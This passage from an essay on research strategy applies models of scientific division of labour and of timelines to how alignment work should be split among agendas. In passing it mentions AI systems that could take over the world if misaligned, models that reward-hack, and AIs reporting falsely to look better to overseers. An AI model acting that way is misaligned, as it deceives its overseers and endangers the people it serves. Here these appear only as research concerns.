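Alexander and colleagues also point out a weakness of mavericks that doesn't appear in the simulation, because a simulated scientist who visits a square always learns its true value. If scientists sometimes made mistakes, mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time because an earlier visitor had wrongly reported that it was worthless. This matters for transformative alignment work, where one team's failure is weak evidence that an agenda can't succeed. A field that values novelty too much might never return to a good idea after a first failed attempt.

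### Explorers and extractors

*The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) uses a different model to show that dividing labour between adventurous and cautious scientists can still help. It distinguishes explorers, who like novel approaches, from extractors, who continue with work that has proved fruitful. Extractors move to the unvisited square closest to the best one somebody else has found. Unlike the followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, they don't repeat what others have done. Explorers move to the unvisited square furthest from everyone else's work, and climb hills when there is no other work nearby.

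Thoma found a limit of one square implausible, so the simulations also varied how far scientists could see and move, from one square upwards. If a turn stands for about two months of research, scientists who see only the next square don't know about work they could be doing themselves within four months.

When scientists could see and move only one square, explorers did best by themselves. After 50 turns, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the landscape's total significance, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors had found 8 percent. From three squares upwards the mixture did best, because extractors could learn of the explorers' best discoveries and reach them. Its advantage grew with distance up to ten squares, the largest limit Thoma tested. When scientists could move anywhere on the map, mixing still helped, but overall progress was slower than at ten squares. Thoma suggests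 that extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one.

If alignment is similar, paying people to explore will achieve little unless others notice their findings and can build on them. A theorist's result about idealised agents can't help a team that trains models if nobody on the team understands it. Funding people who can work in both areas, or giving experimenters time to learn the theory, might do more good than funding another theorist. How much more depends on how far alignment researchers can move from their current work, which we can't learn from the simulation.

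At a distance of ten squares, extractors also discovered more than four times as much significance per turn as explorers, even though the group needed explorers to do its best. Thoma suggests that prestige, grants for novel work and the excitement of doing something new may make up for this disadvantage. Alignment funders would have to judge explorers partly by what other people did with their discoveries, because explorers' own output would make them look unproductive.

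### How sharing results can mislead a field

Scientists in these landscapes learn the truth about an approach as soon as they try it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when results can mislead. His simulated scientists choose between an established option, whose value they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They learn about the new option only when somebody tests it, and each scientist tests whichever option she currently thinks is better.

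Suppose four medical researchers think the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one is 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who think it is probably better test it. The treatment really is better, but each gets a slightly discouraging result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 16 percent. When all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again and the better treatment is permanently abandoned.

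If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56 percent and she would have continued. Her next experiment might have corrected the mistake. Limited communication can thus preserve transient diversity, a spread of researchers over rival approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested. Unlike Kitcher's solution, it doesn't require anyone to work on an approach she thinks is worse, because researchers who have seen different evidence disagree about which approach is better.

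Zollman simulated this process in groups with different patterns of communication, 10,000 times for each. In a "cycle" each scientist saw the results of two neighbours, and in a "complete" network everyone saw all the results. Groups in cycles were slower but more often right. With ten scientists, the chance of settling on the better option was about 97 percent in a cycle and 89 percent in a complete network. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the six-scientist networks, the best predictor of success was how few of the possible connections existed. Both good and misleading results spread slowly in networks with few connections.

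In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs also preserve diversity, because a few bad results don't change their minds. But when stubbornness is combined with limited communication, diversity lasts too long, and the group does worse than with either alone. Alignment may have some of both, with researchers who hold strong views about which agenda is hopeless and mostly read work from their own camp.

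### How narrow the effect is

In these simulations, the new option succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated them with other parameter values. When six scientists each ran 1,000 trials per round and the new option succeeded 51 percent of the time, a cycle was only about two percentage points more reliable than a complete network. At 53 percent or more, there was effectively no difference.

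The benefit also shrank with more data per round or more scientists. With 100 scientists and the original tiny difference between the options, scientists in the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time, and those in the cycle did so 100 percent of the time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, or about five months and 38 years if each round were a week.

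Sparse communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, either because there are few researchers or little data, or because the options are difficult to tell apart. Much transformative alignment work seems to fit this description. Few people do it, results are rare, and a good theory of agents may look much like a bad one for years. So the effect may still apply to alignment, even though it is narrow.

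But Rosenstock and colleagues argue that reducing communication is a poor remedy even then, because a community most needs its members' findings when data are scarce. In their simulations, adding researchers or collecting more data per round improved reliability by the same amount and slowed the community less. If neither is possible, they recommend changing the rule that each researcher always tests the option she thinks is best.

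### Speed and reliability when time is short

Zollman counted a run as a success however long it took, but a field with a deadline needs the right answer in time. The ten scientists eventually succeed 97 percent of the time in a cycle and 89 percent in a complete network. If the complete network always finishes before the deadline, the slower cycle is better only when at least 92 percent of its successes also come in time. If one in ten comes too late, the cycle's chance of success by the deadline falls to about 87 percent, below the complete network's 89 percent.

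Even this comparison overstates the cycle's advantage, because the percentages cover only cases in which the new option is better. When the old option is better, every network eventually settles on it, and Zollman found that the pattern of communication affects only how soon. If the new option has a one in five chance of being better, the cycle's eight-point advantage shrinks to 1.6 points averaged over all cases. A deadline also makes exploration less valuable in general, since less time remains to use what it reveals.

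A field may not need to agree, though. In Zollman's model, the group succeeds only when everyone is almost certain that the new option is better. An alignment method could prevent a catastrophe while half the field still doubted it, as long as the companies building the most powerful systems used it. If so, measuring the time to full agreement makes the drawback of diversity look larger than it is. The right measure depends on whether a small group with a good method could persuade those companies to adopt it.

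Alignment researchers can avoid much of this trade-off by sharing everything while some of them continue with approaches that currently look worse. Suppose a funder had paid the most optimistic of the four medical researchers to test the new treatment once more, whatever the others found. If a result can only be encouraging or discouraging, she has a 60 percent chance of an encouraging one, which would bring her estimate back to about 56 percent, and she would then continue by choice. Everyone would see the same evidence, and the field would run one extra experiment instead of slowing down all its communication.

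Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also worry that methods of creating diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. They favour using funding bodies to coordinate research topics and requiring companies to share their research. Both seem suited to alignment, where a few companies hold results that outsiders can't see. A funder could support a transformative agenda for, say, two years regardless of early results, and then decide whether to continue. The commitment has to end, or it would keep people on a failed approach.

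Researchers could also be less quick to copy whoever is ahead. Wu's *Better than Best* compares groups whose members always switch to the best solution they know of with groups whose members switch to a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The second rule can produce better results because members don't all adopt the same solution. A completely connected group that uses it can outperform a very sparsely connected group whose members always choose the best solution.

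### Where new agendas come from

So far, the options have existed from the start and scientists have only had to find or compare them. But somebody has to invent a new agenda, and the time this takes is time not spent on existing ones. De Langhe's *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) deals with both uses of researchers' time together. Researchers gain by working on the same theory as others, because they can specialise and share tools. But the theory's most interesting and easiest questions get used up. De Langhe gives the value of one more contribution as

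(*A* + 1)^*α* / (*P* + 1),

where *A* is the number of people now working on the theory, *P* is the number of contributions anyone has ever made to it, and *α* measures how much people gain from working together. A brand-new theory has no researchers and no contributions, so its value is always 1. Each researcher chooses at random, with probabilities in proportion to these values.

Suppose *α* is 2 and 100 researchers have each made one contribution to the only existing theory. The next contribution to it is worth 101, so each researcher has about a 1 percent chance of starting a new theory instead. If nearly everyone stayed, the value would fall to about 10 after ten rounds and about 1 after a hundred, raising the chance of starting a new theory to 9 percent and then 50 percent. No planner has to decide when to explore, yet De Langhe reports a robust cycle in which a theory attracts people,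 becomes less rewarding as they use it up, and loses them to new ones.

The formula also shows why founding an agenda alone is hard and why, as with Kitcher's S-shaped returns, a team can do what its members could not do separately. If one researcher leaves after the old theory's ten rounds and makes one contribution to a new theory, the next contribution is worth 2 in the new theory and about 9 in the old one. If ten people leave together and each make one contribution, the next is worth 11 in the new theory and about 7.6 in the old one.

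Alignment may not correct itself like this, because the formula doesn't measure whether a theory is true or useful. Researchers leave a theory when easy contributions run out. Incremental alignment work may not run out for a long time, since each new generation of models brings new failures to fix. In De Langhe's terms, good questions would keep coming, so researchers would have little reason to look for other agendas, even if the existing ones could never solve the main problem. A funder who wanted new agendas would then have to pay for them directly.

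### How much such simple models can support

Weisberg and Muldoon warned that it was too early to draw quantitative conclusions from their landscape. Alexander and colleagues go further and doubt that such a simulation can ever show that diversity is useful, though they don't deny that it is. The benefits of different search strategies depend on the shape of the landscape, and scientists know very little about that shape.

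Rosenstock and colleagues are less pessimistic. They would base advice only on results that hold up when a model's parameter values and structure change. The case for sparse communication fails this test. In related models, well-connected groups do better when scientists explore on their own initiative, or when some participants are trying to mislead the rest. A field could tell whether its members should talk less only if it knew how much better the new theory is, which is what its research is supposed to discover. The case for transient diversity passes the test, at least when the problem is hard. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) likewise found that diversity helps only when problems are hard enough, and *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence* (Grim, Singer and colleagues) found that the effect of a network depends on the question its members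 are trying to answer.

Historical evidence supports the models less than the modellers hoped. Zollman's main example was that doctors in the middle of the twentieth century gave up the correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Zollman blamed the wide acceptance of one misleading study from 1954. Historians later searched the medical literature from the decade before the study and concluded that doctors had already abandoned the idea. They suspect that clear cases of too much communication harming science may be hard to find.

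Laboratory experiments have given the models somewhat more support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews several in which people searched for good solutions while seeing only some of the others' attempts. Limiting what they saw sometimes improved the group's performance by making people try a wider range of solutions. Zollman adds that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review in a psychology journal, argues that many apparently different ways of helping groups, from individual inertia to errors in communication, work because they increase transient diversity, the temporary variety in the solutions a group considers.

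This agreement is encouraging, but it could come from a shared mistake, and philosophers dispute whether agreement among idealised models counts as evidence at all. The models share an assumption that is especially doubtful for alignment, which is that scientists' results can mislead by chance but are not biased. Under that assumption, enough testing will usually reveal which option is better. But if a method does well on proxy tasks with today's models and would fail on a superintelligence, more tests of the same kind will only make everyone more confident in it. Keeping several agendas alive then helps only if they use different kinds of evidence, because teams with different methods could all be misled by the same benchmark.

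## Models of risky projects and deadlines

In Kitcher's model every success counts equally, and the simulated scientists mostly look for the option that is better on average. Transformative work is different because it usually produces nothing. Whether a field should accept that risk depends on how its results combine and how much time it has.

### When a long shot is worth its cost

Suppose a field can run either 20 safe projects, each certain to produce a result worth 1, or 20 risky ones. Each risky project has a 5 percent chance of producing a result worth 10 and otherwise produces nothing. If payoffs are additive, the safe projects are worth 20 in total, while the risky ones are worth an average of 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10. Choosing the risky projects therefore halves the field's expected output.

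Now suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes a single result worth at least 5, and smaller results don't help. The safe projects never produce one. The chance that all 20 risky projects fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. The risky projects now have the advantage because the outcome depends on the field's best result instead of its average, even though the projects themselves haven't changed.

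In this example, a field that doesn't know whether it needs a result worth 5 or only one worth 1 can hedge with little loss by replacing one of 20 risky projects with a safe one. It is then certain to succeed if a result worth 1 is enough, and has a 62 percent chance if it needs a result worth 5. If both cases are equally likely, this mixture succeeds 81 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for all risky projects and 50 percent for all safe ones. Real incremental work can fail, so a real hedge would need more than one safe project in twenty.

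Results may also add up towards a threshold. Suppose the 20 projects must produce at least 25 in total. Twenty safe projects fall short, and 20 risky ones need three successes, which happens only 8 percent of the time. The best choice is 15 safe projects and 5 risky ones, which has a 23 percent chance of reaching the threshold because a single risky success is then enough. Alignment could easily be like this, with better graders and monitoring taking developers part of the way and one large advance covering the remaining distance.

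All these figures assume that the risky projects fail independently. If the 20 projects consisted of five teams on each of four ideas, and the teams on an idea all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one result worth 10 would fall from 64 to 19 percent. If they were all versions of one idea, the chance would be 5 percent. The expected total would still be 10 in both cases, so similarity does no harm when payoffs add, but it matters a great deal when the field needs one big success.

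### Would competing researchers take the right risks?

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) examines whether competition leads researchers to choose the right projects. In its model, two teams work on the same problem. Each chooses a project, and chance determines how good its result is. Society uses only the better result, and the team that produced it takes the whole reward. This creates a problem because each team has a strong incentive to be the winner, even though society benefits equally from a given result whichever team produces it.

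The teams therefore choose projects that are too similar. Suppose both use a standard method with a 40 percent chance of working, and it works for both teams or for neither. They split the prize if both succeed, so each expects 20 percent of it. If one team switched to an unrelated method with a 20 percent chance, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 40 to 52 percent. But the switching team's expected share would fall to 16 percent of the prize, while its rival's would rise to 36 percent. The team would gain from switching only if the new method had more than a 25 percent chance, even though society would gain from any chance above zero.

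Dasgupta and Maskin proved that this bias towards similarity holds quite generally when projects either succeed or fail, and also when results vary in quality, if the probabilities are suitably symmetric. They also point out that basic research sometimes has a single right approach that nobody can identify in advance, so one project's failure makes another's success more likely. That would make it even more wasteful for everyone to try the same thing.

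Their result about risk is harder to apply to alignment. In their example, the quality of one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other team can choose the same range, or a range from 3 to 6 with the same average. The wider range raises the expected quality of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain of 0.22 for society. The team that takes the risk gains 0.28, of which 0.06 comes from its rival. If the risky project cost an extra 0.25, the team would still choose it, even though society would be better off without it.

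So society wants some risk here, and competition produces too much. But the proof requires good results not to become rare too quickly. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a result of quality *x*, the condition is

1 + *x* *f*′(*x*)/*f*(*x*) > 0,

which means that a result twice as good must be more than half as likely. Transformative research probably fails this test, since most attempts produce very little and a large advance is extremely rare.

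When the condition fails, the bias can go the other way. In the earlier example, the safe project is worth 1 and the risky one has a 5 percent chance of being worth 10. If both teams choose the safe project and split the reward, each expects 0.5. If one switches to the risky project, it still expects 0.5, but the expected value of the better result rises from 1 to 1.45. The entire gain goes to its rival, which now wins 95 percent of the time. Even if the chance of success were 10 percent, making the two projects equal in expected value, the switching team would gain only 0.5 while society gained 0.9. For long shots like these, a field that relies on competition may well take too little risk, as well as having too many similar projects.

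Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competing teams spend too much on improving their own results. If one team has invested so heavily that it will probably do very well, society gains little when the other does the same, but that second team may still gain a better chance of winning. They leave open whether competition leads to too much research overall. Like the case for the priority rule, these results depend on a second success adding little, which may not be true in alignment.

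### Exploration when time is running out

Risk is also harder to justify when little time remains to use a success. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5 per period. An untried option has a 30 percent chance of paying 1 in every period and otherwise never pays anything, and one try reveals which. With *T* periods left, the safe option pays 0.5*T*. Trying the new option first, and going back to the safe one if it fails, pays on average

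0.3*T* + 0.7 × 0.5(*T* − 1) = 0.65*T* − 0.35.

Trying raises the expected total from 1.5 to 1.6 when three periods are left, but lowers it from 1 to 0.95 when only two are left. It lowers the expected result by 0.2 in the first period and raises it by 0.15 in each later one, so it yields a net gain only if at least two periods follow the first.

Research takes longer to evaluate. If people needed three periods to find out whether the new option worked, the test would be worthwhile only with more than seven periods left. If the new option also produced no benefit during those three periods, as a theory produces none until somebody completes it, they would need more than 13. An agenda that takes three years to evaluate can therefore be a poor choice even with ten years left.

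Exploring stays worthwhile closer to a deadline for a group than for an individual, because one person can test a new option for everyone. Suppose 100 researchers have two periods left. If they all stay with the safe option, they produce 100. If one of them tries the new option and everyone switches when it works, they produce about 115 on average. Even if only one colleague could follow her, the gain of 0.3 in the last period would exceed the 0.2 lost by trying. A short deadline is therefore a much stronger reason to have few explorers than to have none. The reason to have none is weaker still when others can quickly take up what the explorers find.

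The answer changes again if the field must reach a threshold. With two periods left and a required total of 2, the safe option is certain to fail, while the untried one has a 30 percent chance of success. People who think incremental work can't reach the required level should therefore keep trying long shots until the end, even though the odds keep getting worse. This may explain why researchers who agree about the deadline can draw opposite conclusions about what to work on.

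### Kitcher's split with a deadline

A deadline also changes how many people each agenda should get. Kitcher's formula used the same responsiveness *k* for both agendas, so it first needs extending. Let the incremental agenda have ceiling *p*₁ and responsiveness *k*₁, and the transformative one *p*₂ and *k*₂. The last person on each adds the same amount when

*p*₁*k*₁e^(−*k*₁*n*) = *p*₂*k*₂e^(−*k*₂(*N* − *n*)),

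which gives

*n* = [*k*₂*N* + ln(*p*₁*k*₁/*p*₂*k*₂)] / (*k*₁ + *k*₂).

Take 100 researchers and the same ceilings as before, 50 and 20 percent. Let *k*₁ be 0.05 and *k*₂ be 0.01, so that transformative work responds five times more slowly. The best split is then about 59 to 41. (Equal values of 0.05 happened to give the same split, but for a different reason. Here the transformative agenda starts more slowly and also takes longer to fill up.)

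Suppose that both values of *k* are proportional to the time available. If *t* is the time available divided by the original time, the best number of people on incremental work is about 17 + 42/*t*. With half the time, this is 101, so everyone should do incremental work. With twice the time, it is only 38, because the incremental agenda would be close to its ceiling by then and the slower one would still have room to improve.

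If the field thinks the full time and half the time are equally likely, the best fixed split is about 76 to 24.

| Split (incremental to transformative) | Success with full time | Success with half the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 to 41 | 54% | 42% | 48.2% |
| 76 to 24 | 53% | 45% | 49.0% |
| 100 to 0 | 50% | 46% | 47.8% |

Planning for the average deadline would put about 73 people on incremental work, so accounting for uncertainty puts a few more people on the work that produces results early. A field that plans for one deadline and faces the other loses about 4 percentage points, while the 76 to 24 split loses only about 1 point under either deadline.

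The best split also depends on how much a transformative success is worth relative to an incremental one. If it were worth five times as much, the best split would put 68% of researchers on transformative work with the full time, and still 53% with half the time.

If people could change agendas freely, the field could do better than any fixed split. Everyone would do incremental work for the first half of the time. If the early deadline then passed without a catastrophe, 82 people would move to transformative work and 18 would stay. This plan gives a 46 percent chance of success with the short deadline and 54 percent with the long one, the highest possible for each. The result seems to favour doing incremental work first, but it depends on the formula treating people and time as interchangeable, so that 82 people working for half the time achieve as much as 41 working for all of it.

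### Work that must happen in sequence

In much research, some steps can't start until others finish. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey rests on the one below.

Suppose a theory of agents needs four consecutive steps of three years each, and extra people can't shorten any of them, so it takes 12 years. If the deadline is equally likely to come in 8 years or in 16, a group that starts now has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, assuming that every step works. A group that starts five years from now has no chance. By contrast, a project that needs 60 person-years of testing models for reward hacks could employ 12 people for five years or 60 people for one. It could start as late as a year before the deadline, if the field had enough trained people by then.

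*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why extra researchers eventually stop helping. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, try out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. People must also combine their findings and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell writes about AI research in general, where more computer chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each experiment finish sooner. He says researchers have barely studied how far such work can be divided, and nobody seems to have measured it for alignment agendas.

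Long serial agendas need an early start more than they need a large share of the field. If transformative work is mostly serial, theorists who wait until the incremental work is done will start too late. But serial work also needs few people, since extra ones can't speed it up. In the example with the full deadline, moving three people away from an incremental agenda that has all 100 researchers lowers its chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. With half the time, the loss is 0.3 points. Putting those three people on a long theoretical project would be worth that loss even if the project had only a 1 percent chance of finishing in time and succeeding.

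In this model, an agenda that can't be finished before the deadline has no value. Vladimir_Nesov disagrees, because AIs that do research could later take up even a very incomplete agenda (*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, 2025).

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in his essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He also thought an early start might easily be on the wrong problem, and starting a chain of dependent steps early is only worthwhile if the first steps go in the right direction.

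### Whether to spend effort early or late

Ord's main concern in July 2014 was this risk of working on the wrong thing. He argued that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Recruiting people might be worth ten times as much if done early, because the recruits would bring in others. Choosing a direction and improving skills are also more useful early. He therefore recommended concentrating on those activities for the next decade and postponing most direct research, except what was needed to choose a direction or make the field credible.

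That advice assumed there was a lot of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Both of his reasons for delaying direct work are much weaker if decisive systems may arrive within a few years, because a recruit might not finish training in time and researchers can already study systems much like the ones they worry about.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early even if advanced AI is probably decades away. If AI came soon, few people would have worked on safety by then, so each person's work would matter more. The argument depends on diminishing returns. Someone who has no idea whether a problem needs ten person-years or ten thousand should expect each doubling of total effort to add about the same chance of success. One more person-year is then worth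 about 1/*r*, where *r* is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"). The value of work aimed at the soon case, relative to work aimed at the later case, is the product of three ratios: how likely the cases are, how relevant today's work would be to each, and, inversely, how much total effort each would receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the median estimates, the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and it would receive a tenth as much total effort. Work on the soon case was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though that case was less likely.

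A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so raising the total effort so far by 1 percent raises all later totals by 1 percent. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The median estimate was three times as much for the later case, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes the later case somewhat more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates also varied widely. With the lowest estimated ratio of total effort, 1.4, instead of the median, the first model gives about 0.5 rather than 3.3.

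With the recent forecasts, both models favour the soon case. If soon and later were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, the first model would favour it by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. This gives some support to incremental work. Cotton-Barratt suggested that preparing for early AI might mean making assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive and solving some cases, instead of looking for a comprehensive solution. But he also recommended a portfolio of separate efforts, because one strategy might not handle both early and later AI well.

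In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. His example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value. He thinks people already working on AI risk probably do too little work that needs five years or more, including foundational research, but that the rest of the world should prepare more for transformative AI arriving early.

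The same calculation favours slow projects much less if decisive AI is expected sooner. Someone who saw an 80 percent chance of it within five years would count only 20 percent of the book's value, so the book would have to be more than five times as good as a project with immediate results. Transformative work may sometimes be that much better. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still argued for a balanced portfolio.

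### Gan's models of when to do safety research

Gan's model of risk ceilings makes it possible to calculate whether safety research should come early or late. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Suppose an AI company pauses development for a short time to do safety research and then continues as before. Each month of pause lowers *H* by about

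*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger from the AI the company already has. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development continues, because less danger remains for the knowledge to prevent and the existing AI becomes more dangerous. By about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

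Learning first is therefore best in the main scenario. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power freed from development going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later starting date does better. Gan then tested two reasons for waiting. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end, starting at once is still best. If half of the safety knowledge stops being useful as AI advances, the best date moves to about month two, but the delay gains almost nothing. Waiting helps noticeably only if both are true, in which case the best date is month nine and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once.

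Gan's companion paper, on where extra computing power for safety should come from, reaches a similar conclusion. If the computing power is taken from customers, the company should usually take more of it early, unless safety research becomes much more productive later. Some older economic models instead had societies spend more on safety as they grew richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions: lost services count equally whenever customers lose them, the danger ends when the period of rapid development does, and learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount.

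Both papers model how one company divides its computing power, not how people are divided between agendas. The difference matters because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After pausing for a year, a company can therefore follow its original development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, which leaves much more for safety. The number of trained alignment researchers grows far more slowly, and it is harder to move a researcher to a new field than a chip to a new task.

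Gan's point about knowledge that stops being useful still suggests which kind of work to do first. A fix for one model's reward hacks may be worthless for the next model, and better tools may soon make such fixes easier to find. A theorem about agents, if it is relevant at all, should stay relevant. On that reasoning, a field should start its most durable work early and leave work on a particular model until that model exists. This agrees with the argument from serial work, but nearsightedness also does the most damage to durable work, because nobody can test early on whether a theorem is relevant.

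### Planning for the scenarios where work matters

In all these calculations, an unlikely scenario can determine which agenda researchers should choose. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI companies will solve alignment whatever the field does, a 30 percent chance that nobody can solve it in time, and a 20 percent chance that the outcome depends on the field's work. Every agenda does equally well in the first two scenarios, so researchers should pick the one that works best in the third, while still giving that scenario only a 20 percent chance.

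Some people use this reasoning to argue for planning around short timelines, where fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger is greater. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which also published Ord's essay, gives a more mixed answer. It separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given plan would do if the scenario came true. More time lets the field grow and understand the problem better. It may also make survival more valuable, because society has longer to prepare for other dangers, such as a few people gaining extreme power. The note estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore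 do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

The note concludes that researchers who can do useful work immediately may well reach that level and should then focus on short timelines. Funders probably have more leverage on somewhat longer timelines, since large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. The note is rough by its own description, and its estimates are judgments, but the distinction between people and money seems useful. An experienced engineer might do the most good on an incremental agenda while a funder does the most good by paying to train theorists.

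The same reasoning applies to how hard alignment is. Some researchers act as if it were easy because they think the field has no hope otherwise. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* objects that they should multiply the probability of each case by what they could achieve in it, and compare the results. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is hard. A researcher could lower the risk by 2 percentage points through incremental work if alignment is easy, or by 0.6 points through transformative work if it is hard. The expected reduction is 0.4 points for incremental work and 0.48 points for transformative work, so she should choose transformative work. If she could lower the risk by only 0.4 points in the hard case, the expected reduction from transformative work would be 0.32 points, and she should choose incremental work.

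*Which questions can't we punt* gives related advice about research that would matter only if AI can't help with it in time. It recommends planning such work specifically for that situation, instead of making an ordinary plan and discounting its value. But when researchers compare the plan with others, they still have to weight its value by the probability that its assumptions hold. A transformative project might need a late deadline, a theory that applies to real systems, and companies willing to use it. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the project has a one-in-eight chance of mattering. The value of incremental plans has to be discounted in the same way, because they also rely on assumptions, such as that a safeguard tested on today's models will still work on much stronger ones.

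## Does quick feedback distort beliefs about what matters?

Every calculation so far has relied on estimates of how likely an agenda is to succeed and how much its success would help. Researchers form these estimates while they work, and incremental work gives them far more encouragement, which could make it seem more important than it is.

Quick feedback could distort beliefs about what matters in at least three ways, which critics often treat as a single problem. People who get no results may leave an agenda while everyone else carries on as before. People may give up on an approach after a few disappointing attempts, and so never see the evidence that would correct their low opinion of it. Being good at working on a problem may also lead people to think it matters.

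When researchers leave, headcounts change even if nobody believes anything false. Giving up early causes researchers to misjudge an agenda's chance of success. Of these three effects, only the tendency to value what one is good at directly distorts beliefs about importance.

To tell these explanations apart, somebody could ask researchers to rate an agenda's importance and its chance of success separately, before they start work on it and again some years later, even if they have left by then. If departures explain the field's drift, each person's ratings will stay much the same. If people give up too early, their ratings of the chance of success will fall after a bad run and recover when they see other people's results. If people value what they are good at, their ratings of importance will rise and fall with their own results, even when those results are no evidence of importance. This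 last pattern would be hard to establish, because researchers can also learn from years of work on a problem that it doesn't matter. A training programme that assigned newcomers to agendas by lottery would make the comparison much cleaner.

A single survey can't separate the explanations. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between incremental and transformative work, and each thinks their own kind matters more. Every year, 80 percent of the incremental researchers produce results and stay, but only 40 percent of the transformative ones do. After two years, 32 incremental and 8 transformative researchers remain. Even if nobody has changed their mind, a survey would find that 80 percent of the field thinks incremental work matters more, up from 50 percent.

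### People without results leave

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers.

Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it really knows even when a false report would look better to its overseers. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AIs argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. He produces small but tangible outputs and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep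 paying him. His outputs are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure how much they help humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on whatever is easy.

The story would be just as plausible if debate were the better agenda, and Wentworth accepts that under this model the easy problems could be the right ones. So selection is a good reason not to treat an agenda's popularity as evidence of its importance, but it isn't evidence that the popular work is unimportant. Wentworth thinks the popular work is unimportant, but he assumes this in the essay and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

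Alice may not have done anything wrong, either. If she can't make progress, another month of her time adds nothing to the agenda's chance of success, and she may do more good in governance. But when she leaves, the field loses her understanding of why the problem is hard. A funder who pays only for outputs has no reason to pay her to write that down or to teach the next person who tries.

Wentworth thinks selection also works on whole theories of AI risk. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to build advanced AI first but needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that can be stretched to justify going ahead. The company adopts the second view, in a version even more favourable to racing than the adviser's own. Nobody needs to be dishonest for this to happen, and the favoured theory might be correct,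 but its success inside the company would give an outsider very little evidence of that.

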